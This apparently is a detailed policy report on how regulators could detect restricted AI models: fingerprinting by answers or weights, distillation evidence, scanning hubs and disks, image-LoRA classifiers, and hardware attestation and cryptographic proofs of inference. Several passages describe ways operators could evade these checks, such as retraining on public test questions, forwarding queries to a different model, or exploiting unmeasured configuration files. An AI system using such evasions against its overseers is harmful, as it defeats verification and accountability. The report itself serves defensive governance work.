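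These figures account only for chance in the choice of prompts, so they don't give the probability that the suspect is innocent. The closest pair in the collection was two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, neither derived from the other. If an investigator suspected that one was a copy of the other and used only controls with agreement rates near 33 percent, z would be about 14 and the false accusation would look almost certainly correct. Adding prompts doesn't solve this problem. Nikolić and colleagues found that precision, the share of accusations that are correct, fell as they added prompts, because the test began to detect resemblances unrelated to copying.

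The evaluation covered two collections, one with 10 original models and 100 derivatives, the other with 57 originals and 383 known parent-and-derivative pairs. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. With only four randomly chosen controls, that share dropped to 55 percent on the first collection and below 10 percent on the second, which included specialised models. To test a medical model fairly, an investigator needs other medical models among the controls.

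Stemma, the method of Zhang, Safronov and Martin, gets more information from each question by looking for shared mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and keeps 40 that the restricted model answers wrongly. The model must favour its wrong answer by a wide margin and usually give the same answer when the options are reordered. An unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. On 40 questions chosen this way, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version gave the same answer to 39, while Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

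Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In the same comparison, Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4 percent and LLMmap 10.2 percent. Preparing the questions took about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

A false positive rate of 1 percent is still too high for a broad search. If ten services out of 1,000 secretly ran a restricted model, Stemma would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about ten others. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on fewer than seven false positives among 672 unrelated pairs. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say the scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement. A match is better treated as a reason to ask for the weight files, which allow much stronger tests.

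### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids false accusations caused by similar training data. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, and a model memorises texts from late in training slightly better than those from early on. The test checks whether the suspect model also assigns higher probability to the texts that came later in the developer's training order. A separately trained model may have learned from the same texts, but its predictions are unrelated to the random order in which another developer used them.

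The effect is tiny. The correlation between a text's position and its predictability was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. The strength of the evidence is roughly

t = correlation × √(number of texts)

A correlation of 0.01 gives a t of 1 with 10,000 texts, which could easily happen by chance, but a t of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²² with a million texts. The researchers tested more than 40 further-trained versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of those six had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so hiding a model's origin this way would seriously degrade the model. A less direct version of the test also works on services that return text without probabilities.

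The test's main drawback is that the investigator must know the order in which the model saw its training data, and developers often keep that data secret. A company whose closed model had been stolen could run the test itself, and could give a court the order of some harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An American investigator looking for a Chinese open-weight model would be unlikely to get even that partial order.

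### Instructions, filters and further training

Most services add hidden instructions to the customer's question, for example telling the model to act as a bank's assistant. Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested Stemma on seven chat models with 11 variations each, including role-play instructions, added documents and different randomness settings. Stemma detected 93.5 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for the best of four older methods.

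A difference in formatting seems to explain much of the gap. Chat models take input with markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, while the base models they are built from continue raw text. The older methods did very badly when they prepared a fingerprint in one format and tested the suspect model in the other. When both steps used raw text, the best older method found 81.6 percent of related pairs, compared with 89.8 percent for Stemma. An outside investigator often can't choose the format, because the service adds the markers automatically.

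A filter can interfere with identification more than hidden instructions can. Stemma counts an unusable reply as a mismatch, so a bank's assistant that refuses exam questions will look unrelated to any model. Neither Stemma's makers nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against an operator trying to evade them. Stemma takes its questions from a public exam, so an operator could train the model to answer them differently. Private questions would make this harder. The operator could also send questions from suspicious accounts to another model.

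Ordinary further training is less of an obstacle to identifying a model. In Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, the true parent was still the most similar model after it in 93 and 89 percent of cases. The Gao test is the exception, because it counts any change to the model as a difference.

### Distillation

A distilled model may resemble the one it learned from without containing any of its weights. Stemma's benchmark counts distilled models as related, so a high score does not establish that anyone copied a file. Resemblance is also poor evidence of distillation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives. Chatbot answers also circulate on the web, where a developer may collect them without querying the chatbot.

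The company that supplied the answers has better evidence in its own records. Large-scale distillation takes millions of requests from accounts with payment details and network addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited links between network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Such evidence can connect accounts to a laboratory but can't show what the laboratory did with the answers, and outsiders can't check it without the logs.

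In June, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi, according to the broadcaster WDEZ. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) put the Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. It also described stolen credit cards and customer requests that laboratories had secretly passed on to Claude.

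The US government made similar accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek used it to train its R1 and V3 models.

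Chinese state media rejected Anthropic's claims. In June, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common in the industry. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional restrictions and the use of the answers to build competing models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much these answers contributed to the Chinese models.

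A supplier could tie suspicious accounts to a training run more directly by giving them a few planted answers and checking whether a later model repeats them. The laboratories may be ready for this, though, since according to the US advisory they check the quality of the answers for signs of such countermeasures.

A ban on possessing a model may not cover a second model distilled from it, even if the distillation is proven, because the distilled model contains no copied weights. A law has to cover distillation explicitly, as the American rule of 2025 did, or forbid models by their purpose, as the British offence does. The American rule's threshold, a tenth of the new model's training operations, could still miss a large distillation campaign. If a laboratory collected 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each and used them once in a training run of ten trillion tokens, they would make up only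 about 1.5 percent of the run, although a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect on a model's abilities.

### Private use

An investigator can sometimes identify a model from published text, without access to the service that runs it. Kuditipudi and colleagues also looked for traces of the training data's order in text alone. One version of their test needed at least several hundred thousand tokens, so a handful of social media posts would not be enough. Another needed only a few hundred tokens, but the developer had to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in new orders. The researchers tried this second version mainly on very small models, and it stopped working reliably after further training on as little as 1 percent of the original number of documents.

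An investigator has no answers to test when a firm uses a restricted model only on its own records, or when a person runs one at home.

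## Finding copies on hosting sites, networks and private devices

Tests of a model's weights and answers help only when an investigator already has a suspected copy. Finding one means searching public model hubs, cloud storage, file-sharing networks, network traffic and private disks. The search gets harder in roughly that order, mainly because fewer people can read the files at each step.

### Public model hubs

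A model hub is a website where people post weights for others to download. Hugging Face is the best known, and Civitai specialises in image models. Anyone can download a public file and test it, so a regulator could search a hub without its cooperation. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so the regulator can find renamed copies by comparing hashes. Quantising or converting the file changes the hash, but the regulator can still test the downloaded weights for shared descent. An uploader could encrypt the file, but would have to give the password to every intended user.

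These searches work well for a short list of large language models but badly for the British offence, because offenders mostly trade LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), add-on files that change what an image model produces. A LoRA contains only the changes and is often just a few megabytes. Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in a single month, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). Civitai's staff can't check them by generating images, since even attempting to generate child abuse images is illegal in the United States and some other countries. The site therefore depends on users and outsiders to report harmful models.

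Uploaders' descriptions are unreliable. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute collected data on 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hub. Only 21 percent came with a detailed training record, and uploaders can falsify these records.

Both groups have developed tests that produce no images. Suriyakumar and colleagues attach the LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise and record the model's internal activity. A classifier then decides whether the activity looks like that of a LoRA trained on abuse material. It recognised all 126 illegal LoRAs in the study, which the researchers reached through organisations authorised to hold them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless LoRAs for two of the three base models and 4.2 percent for the third. The samples were small, with only 18 illegal LoRAs for one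 base model. A test that missed 15 percent of such files would still catch all 18 about one time in nineteen.

Africa and colleagues classify a LoRA without running the model, by calculating the direction in which the LoRA most strongly pushes the base model's internal numbers. Making the LoRA four times stronger or weaker leaves this direction unchanged, and storing it at 4 bits per weight barely alters it. The researchers could not lawfully train illegal LoRAs, so they trained harmless ones on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. A classifier told the three groups apart with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs of birds, landscapes and other unrelated subjects.

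Nobody has shown that this second test recognises real abuse models, and an age detector would also flag a parent's lawful LoRA of family portraits. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the test, which they kept secret. Both tests are still useful for deciding which files moderators should review first. If a hub received 300,000 LoRAs a month and wrongly flagged 1 percent, it would have about 3,000 innocent files to review. Reviewing them would be a lot of work, but the uploaders would face only a delay.

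### Cloud storage

A cloud storage company usually encrypts its customers' files with keys that it holds, so it can read them. It could hash every file and compare the hashes with those of restricted models. As on a hub, renaming a file would not prevent a match, but detecting altered copies would require the slower weight tests. Police with a court order could require the company to search a particular account and hand over its billing records.

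A customer can prevent all this by encrypting the file before uploading it. The company then stores what looks like random data. Two copies of the same model encrypted with different keys look unrelated, so a hash of one doesn't help find the other. The size may still be suspicious, because few customers upload 1.4 terabytes at once. But film archives and company backups can be just as large, and the customer can split the file.

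Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives storage companies little reason to search private accounts for forbidden models. The offence contains no duty to look for them, and a provider is liable only once it knows of one.

### File-sharing networks and the LLaMA leak

BitTorrent is a system for sharing large files without a central server. A small file called a torrent lists the hashes of all the pieces of the shared file. Each person who downloads the pieces checks them against the hashes and sends them on to others. An investigator with the torrent can join in and see the other participants' internet addresses. The internet provider can usually connect an address to a customer, unless the customer has hidden it behind a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another company's computer.

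A torrent's hashes make an exact copy easy to recognise, whatever its name. A quantised version has different pieces and needs its own torrent, so investigators have to find it separately. Only people who know what an encrypted version contains can recognise it.

The best-known case involves LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights Meta offered to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence on 24 February 2023. A week later, as *The Batch*'s article *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, their weights total about 236 gigabytes (GB), which takes roughly half an hour to send at one gigabit per second. The smallest model needs 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

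Users quickly posted copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face. Meta responded with takedown requests. According to a GitHub notice quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta had called one user's copy an "unauthorized distribution" that infringed its copyright or was otherwise improper. That copy went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to get through various torrents. Someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

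The requests therefore worked against companies with an address and a legal department, and probably made the model harder for casual users to find. They did not recover the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone with a complete copy could share it again, and nobody had a central list of downloaders to contact.

The leak is weaker evidence about what a government could do. Meta sent notices about particular copies, but a state could threaten prosecution. Meta also had less reason to pursue old copies after July 2023, when it published the weights of the successor model, Llama 2. However, Meta did want the copies removed, whereas a developer that releases its weights on purpose, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, will not send takedown requests for the US government.

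### Network traffic

Internet providers, employers and intelligence agencies can watch data as it passes through a network. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so an outside observer can see which computers are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange, but can't calculate a hash of the file. Renaming or converting the file therefore barely changes what the observer sees, except that quantisation makes the transfer smaller.

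The size of a download can still suggest what it contains. Someone who downloads 1.4 terabytes from a model hub may well be fetching Kimi K3 at 4 bits, which takes about three hours at one gigabit per second. But a LoRA of a few megabytes can't be distinguished from a photo by size, and a VPN hides that the data came from a hub. The British offence exempts providers that only carry users' data without choosing the recipient or changing the contents, so they have no legal reason to investigate.

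An employer has better options, because it can block model hubs on its own network or set up its computers so that it can decrypt and inspect their traffic. A developer guarding closed weights can watch for large transfers out of its data centre. If an average answer takes up 4 kilobytes, a one-terabyte model is as much data as 250 million answers, so transferring it should stand out on a connection that normally carries only text. Monitoring might stop a theft in progress, but it can't locate a copy that has already left.

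### Scanning private disks

A company can search its own computers, and police can search a suspect's with a warrant. If a machine is locked and its disk is encrypted, nobody can read the files without the key, but software running on the unlocked machine can read them as easily as the owner can. To find copies held by people who are not under suspicion, a government would have to put such software on everyone's devices, which would raise privacy concerns and produce many false accusations.

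Suppose the software scans 100 million machines, and 1 in 100,000 holds a restricted model. Suppose also that the test never misses a copy and has a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

machines with a restricted model = 100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000

false alarms = (100,000,000 − 1,000) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are correct = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

Ten out of every eleven people flagged would be innocent, even though the test clears 99.99 percent of machines that hold no unauthorised copy. This is because those machines are so much more common than machines that do hold one. If the test has a fixed chance of error for each model it examines, a researcher with 50 lawful models on her disk is about 50 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone with one lawful model.

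Exact hashes avoid this problem almost entirely. Even if every machine held a million files and the list contained 10,000 hashes, the chance of a single accidental match anywhere would be about 10⁻⁵⁹. The more realistic risk is that an official puts the wrong file on the list. But hashes miss altered copies, including the quantised versions that many people download. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 900 of the 1,000 restricted copies have been altered and the list covers only the originals.

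| Search of 100 million machines | Copies found | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 100 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| Similarity test, 1 false positive in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| Similarity test, 1 false positive in 10 million | 1,000 | About 10 | 99% |

The tests that give p-values could in theory reach the accuracy in the last row, but only if few lawful models are related to the restricted one, because related models would match it however strict the cut-off.

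A match from the same test is far more reliable once police have other grounds for suspicion. If they seize 1,000 computers and half of them hold a restricted model, a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce up to 500 correct matches and, on average, 0.05 false ones.

### Seized devices and authorised testers

Police often reach a private computer through an investigation into abuse images, and then have to work out which of its files are illegal models. If the disk is encrypted, British police can, with the proper permission, order a suspect to hand over the key under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, and refusing is a crime. Officers at the border may require a person they reasonably suspect to unlock a device for inspection, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

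Police forces publish little about what they do next. The public version of Europol's (2026) report for EU governments is partly blacked out, but it does describe what investigators might look for. Offenders mostly use a few well-known base models and two common programs for running them. An INTERPOL group has also compiled a list of hundreds of models and LoRAs that dark-web forum users mention by name. A file on that list would be an obvious lead, but file names can be wrong and are easy to change. A hash match with a file from an earlier case is much better evidence.

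A LoRA that an offender trained at home will not match any file from earlier cases. Investigators have to infer its purpose from the weights or from other material on the disk, such as training pictures, prompts and generated images. Forensic companies regard inferring it from the weights as an unsolved problem. In ESGI's *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, the British firm CameraForensics asked a workshop of mathematicians for ways to infer what an image model had been trained on. The firm warned them to distinguish capability from intent, because many models can produce illegal images when given certain prompts, even though nobody trained them to do so.

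The British offence depends on the same distinction, so showing that a model can produce abuse images is not enough to prove it. Checking this by experiment also means creating an illegal image. The tests by Suriyakumar and by Africa could help because they look for signs of what a LoRA was trained on without generating an image. Africa and colleagues invite police to evaluate their method, but neither paper reports that its test has been used in a criminal case.

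The Act provides a defence for people who handle these models to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for members of the intelligence services, and for the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist its online safety work. But according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), existing law prevented developers from testing whether their own models could produce abuse images, or at least made such testing legally risky.

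Sections 111 and 112 of the Act let the Secretary of State authorise testers and protect them from prosecution. In the UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers said they would be able to choose AI developers and charities as testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. Testers may examine whether someone made a model to produce illegal images and whether it can produce them. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for breaches. These sections have been in force since 29 June 2026, but the protection depends on further regulations, which Parliament has to approve.

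### Whether a hosting ban can work

By October 2026 the United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. It was relying instead on procurement bans and technical defences, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Supporters and opponents of a wider ban disagree about whether anyone could enforce it.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes banning open models in general, but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment and argues that such a ban is enforceable. He says people who want a banned model have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He argues that a ban would drive the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies.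 He also points out that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, although some people break those laws.

MacCarthy quotes the opposing view from the journalist Tony Peng, who says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". On this view, a ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers, but bad actors abroad would still download the files. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* similarly argues that theft and intermediaries would defeat controls meant to keep American open models from reaching China, as they already defeat controls on chips. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that people elsewhere will adopt the best models whatever their origin, so an American ban would do little to reduce their use worldwide.

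MacCarthy is right about American hubs and cloud companies. They would probably obey a ban, and hubs can find most copies with existing methods. He is also largely right about very large models such as Kimi K3, which most people can run only on rented servers. A ban on American hosting would leave those people with foreign providers or very expensive hardware.

Ordinary firms would mostly obey the ban as well, if they knew which models they were running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A firm that buys such a product could break the ban without knowing it. The committees contrast these models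 with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which inspectors could locate and remove.

In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Such a rule would work for firms that chose their model themselves, but a firm that gets its model through a supplier can't disclose which one it uses if the supplier hasn't told it.

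For small models on private computers, Peng's argument is stronger. The LLaMA leak shows that people can get weights without a hub, and the smaller ones run on a home computer. According to Europol's report, offenders already prepare for enforcement by advising each other to run models only on their own machines. One dark-web forum devoted to AI-generated abuse images, with more than 165,000 registered accounts, bans requests for online generators. Many offenders still use Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, so old copies can remain useful for years. But hubs still matter, because Europol found that offenders usually start on open sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Removing illegal LoRAs there could make it harder for new offenders to begin, but it would do little about those who already have the files.

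Both sides agree that foreign hosts make enforcement difficult. MacCarthy calls them the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online fraud. Such cooperation seems plausible for models that both governments consider dangerous, but it is much less likely for a leading Chinese model that Washington wants to restrict for commercial or strategic reasons.

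How much the remaining copies matter depends on the purpose of the ban. A ban meant to keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers would succeed if it ended nine-tenths of business use, but a single copy could defeat one meant to keep a model that helps build weapons away from a small group of terrorists. MacCarthy mostly wants a ban for the second kind of danger, where his argument about hubs and clouds is weakest. His argument would be stronger if the government assessed a model before its developer published the weights, while there were few copies to control.

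## Hardware attestation of which model is running

When a model runs on an operator's own servers, outsiders can't read the memory that holds its weights. With attestation, a chip in the server records what software and weights the machine has loaded, then signs a report with a key that the operator doesn't know, so a regulator or customer doesn't have to rely on the operator's account of what is loaded.

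The attestation report usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud customers use this protection to keep their data from the cloud company. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed private AI services around such hardware. A regulator could reuse equipment that companies already have commercial reasons to buy.

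### One server, step by step

Suppose a hosting company tells a regulator that one of its servers runs model M, which is on a list of approved models.

The evidence depends on a secret number that the chip maker fuses into each processor at the factory. An AMD processor derives a signing key from this number and the version numbers of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Changing the firmware version therefore changes the key. AMD also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip, which the regulator can check with a public key from AMD.

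When the server starts, it hashes each component as it loads, before the component runs. The result is a running measurement, which starts at zero and changes with every component:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A toy version replaces each component's hash with a short code. It updates the measurement by multiplying the old value by 10, adding the code and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

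| Component | Code | Calculation | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 10 × 0 + 17 = 17 | 17 |
| Operating system | 42 | 10 × 17 + 42 = 212 | 18 |
| Program that runs the model | 8 | 10 × 18 + 8 = 188 | 91 |
| Weights of M | 65 | 10 × 91 + 65 = 975 | 5 |

If the company loaded a different model with the code 23, the last line would come to 933 and the measurement would be 60. Software can add to the measurement but can't set it back, so a malicious program can't erase the record that it was loaded. With the toy formula, someone could pick a later component that brings the value back to 5, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

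The regulator now sends the server a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, the measurement and the firmware versions. Without the random number, the company could save a report, switch models, and send the saved report again. The report also covers a public key that the protected machine has just created, and the regulator uses this key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine. Otherwise the company could produce reports on one server and use another, running a different model, to answer the regulator's questions.

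Finally, the regulator checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, and looks for the measurement on the approved list. The whole exchange, including a check of an attached AI chip, took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026).

WhatsApp uses a system like this to summarise messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper updated in October 2026, the user's phone checks a new report for every connection. It also checks that the server's software appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, so that Meta can't secretly give one user a different version. The phone checks only the server that coordinates the request, which then checks the servers that run the models.

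The models have their own entries in the log. Meta releases the system's code to researchers but keeps the models private, so an outsider can confirm that Meta has registered a model but not which model it is. A regulator would need to get M's hash from its developer or compute it from published weights.

### From processors to AI chips

Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), so a report on the main processor alone would leave out the most important part of the machine. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, has its own key and certificate and produces its own signed report. In Meta's system, the protected machine requests this report as it starts and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. If they match, the machine opens an encrypted channel to the GPU and continues; otherwise, it shuts down.

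Meta notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the fast links between GPUs, which models too large for one chip need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips protect both, and that protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones after some tuning.

The GPU's report identifies the chip, its firmware and its settings, but not the weights, so software inside the protected machine has to hash the weights and put the result into the signed report. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this once at startup and reuses the hash in every later report. It hashes the base model together with its adapter, a small add-on of the same kind as the LoRAs people trade for image models. If the hash covered only the base model, an operator could attach a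 forbidden LoRA without changing the hash.

Hashing a model as large as Kimi K3, which is 1.4 terabytes, would take about 12 minutes at two gigabytes per second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, which can work on many parts of the file at once.

### Linking an answer to the weights

A report on a server shows what the machine has loaded, but a regulator may later want to know which model wrote a particular answer. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that keeps evidence of this, mainly so that regulators can monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) before a developer releases them. The agents run inside a protected machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100.

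KNOX hashes a model's weights once per run. Each time the model answers, KNOX also hashes the input and the answer, and signs a record equivalent to

H(weights, input, answer)

together with the GPU's report. Suppose a hospital uses a service that supposedly runs M, and a regulator later questions one of the answers. The hospital hands over the input, the answer and the signed record. The regulator checks whether the record contains M's hash and whether the other hashes fit the text. If the company had used another model, or if someone had changed a single word of the answer, they would not match. The tests that work from answers alone need dozens or thousands of questions and still make mistakes, whereas this check needs one answer and has practically no risk of an accidental match.

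An agent may use one model to plan a task and others to carry it out. KNOX records each model separately, so an operator can't plan with an approved model and secretly switch to a restricted one for the rest.

To stop anyone from deleting or reordering records, KNOX links them in a chain:

new chain value = H(old chain value, record number, H(record))

The records are chained together like the measurements at startup, so removing the second of three records changes the final value. The processor therefore needs to sign only one report for the whole run, containing the final chain value and the public half of a key created inside the protected machine. The private half signs the individual records, which is much faster than having the processor sign each one.

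Producing the hardware report took 3 to 5 milliseconds, and each signature took about 0.1 milliseconds. Including all other record-keeping, KNOX added 18 to 53 milliseconds to tasks that took between 2.8 and 231 seconds, always less than 1 percent of the task time. This figure excludes the initial hashing of the weights and the overhead of using a protected machine, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7 percent based on earlier studies. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments tested whether KNOX stops agents from taking forbidden actions. Its design implies that it would also expose a substituted model, provided the hardware and software are sound.

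### Proofs without a trusted chip

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that commits it to one set of weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the user's question. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can use it for a closed model.

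Cryptographic proofs of inference used to be far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee, because it lets a verifier check only part of the calculation.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer.

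*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system from the same month that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, proving a request of 4,096 tokens takes about 93 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Solberg notes that FlashProve handles texts of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of the answer per proof. At its reported speed of 111 tokens per second, each such text takes about nine seconds. Sable covers the whole answer, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak a closed model's weights, so it suits open-weight models.

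| | KNOX | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Under 1%, plus up to 7% for the protected machine | 70–95 times the original | 41–50 times the original |
| Requires trust in a chip maker | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Part of the answer covered | All | One token by default | All |

A regulator could reduce the computing that proofs require by asking for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after the company has given them. If it picked one answer in 1,000, Sable's proofs would add 4 to 5 percent to the company's computing. At that rate, a company that used the wrong model for 10,000 answers would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected.

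But to use these proofs, a company would have to serve its customers a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies slightly with the software and with how many requests the server handles together. A proof requires a calculation that gives the same result every time, so both systems convert the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of cases. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard exams.

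### What the measurement leaves out

Attestation needs far fewer resources, but it can't detect changes to anything the server doesn't measure. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks auditing WhatsApp's system before it launched. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems, eight of them severe.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded a settings file after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used the file to run other code inside the protected machine without changing the measurement, so the attestation report would still have looked valid. The same kind of gap could let an operator load different weights. The measurement also omitted tables that describe the server's hardware to its operating system. Meta now restricts what the settings file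 may contain and checks the tables as the machine starts.

When checking the report, phones accepted the firmware's own statement of its version, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. Meta now checks the version against AMD's certificate. The reports also lacked a fresh random number, so someone who broke into one protected machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this as well. In all, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the underlying technology, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

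Meta wanted to find these gaps, whereas an operator hiding a restricted model would want to keep them open. A regulator therefore has to examine the software as well as collecting its hashes. A dishonest program could load and hash M, then forward every question to another model over the internet, which would make the report accurate but misleading. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for such hardware, makes the general point that a hash means little until someone connects it to an audit. It suggests that one trusted audit could serve all of a vendor's customers.

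The auditor must also confirm that the code he has read produces the exact program on the server. Ideally, he compiles the code himself and gets an identical file. Small differences between computers often prevent this, and Trail of Bits found that Meta's builds were not fully reproducible.

Even a complete measurement may go out of date after the server starts. Gloria Z warns that an attacker who takes over the operating system could replace files while the original measurement remains in place. A similar problem occurs if the program hashes M's file and then quantises the weights as it loads them, because the report shows the original's hash while the server runs a derivative. KNOX has a similar but smaller gap, because the processor's report does not directly confirm that the system has installed its restrictions on each agent. Meta limits the risk by restarting its protected machines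 regularly and removing nearly everything they don't need.

### The maker's keys and the owner's access

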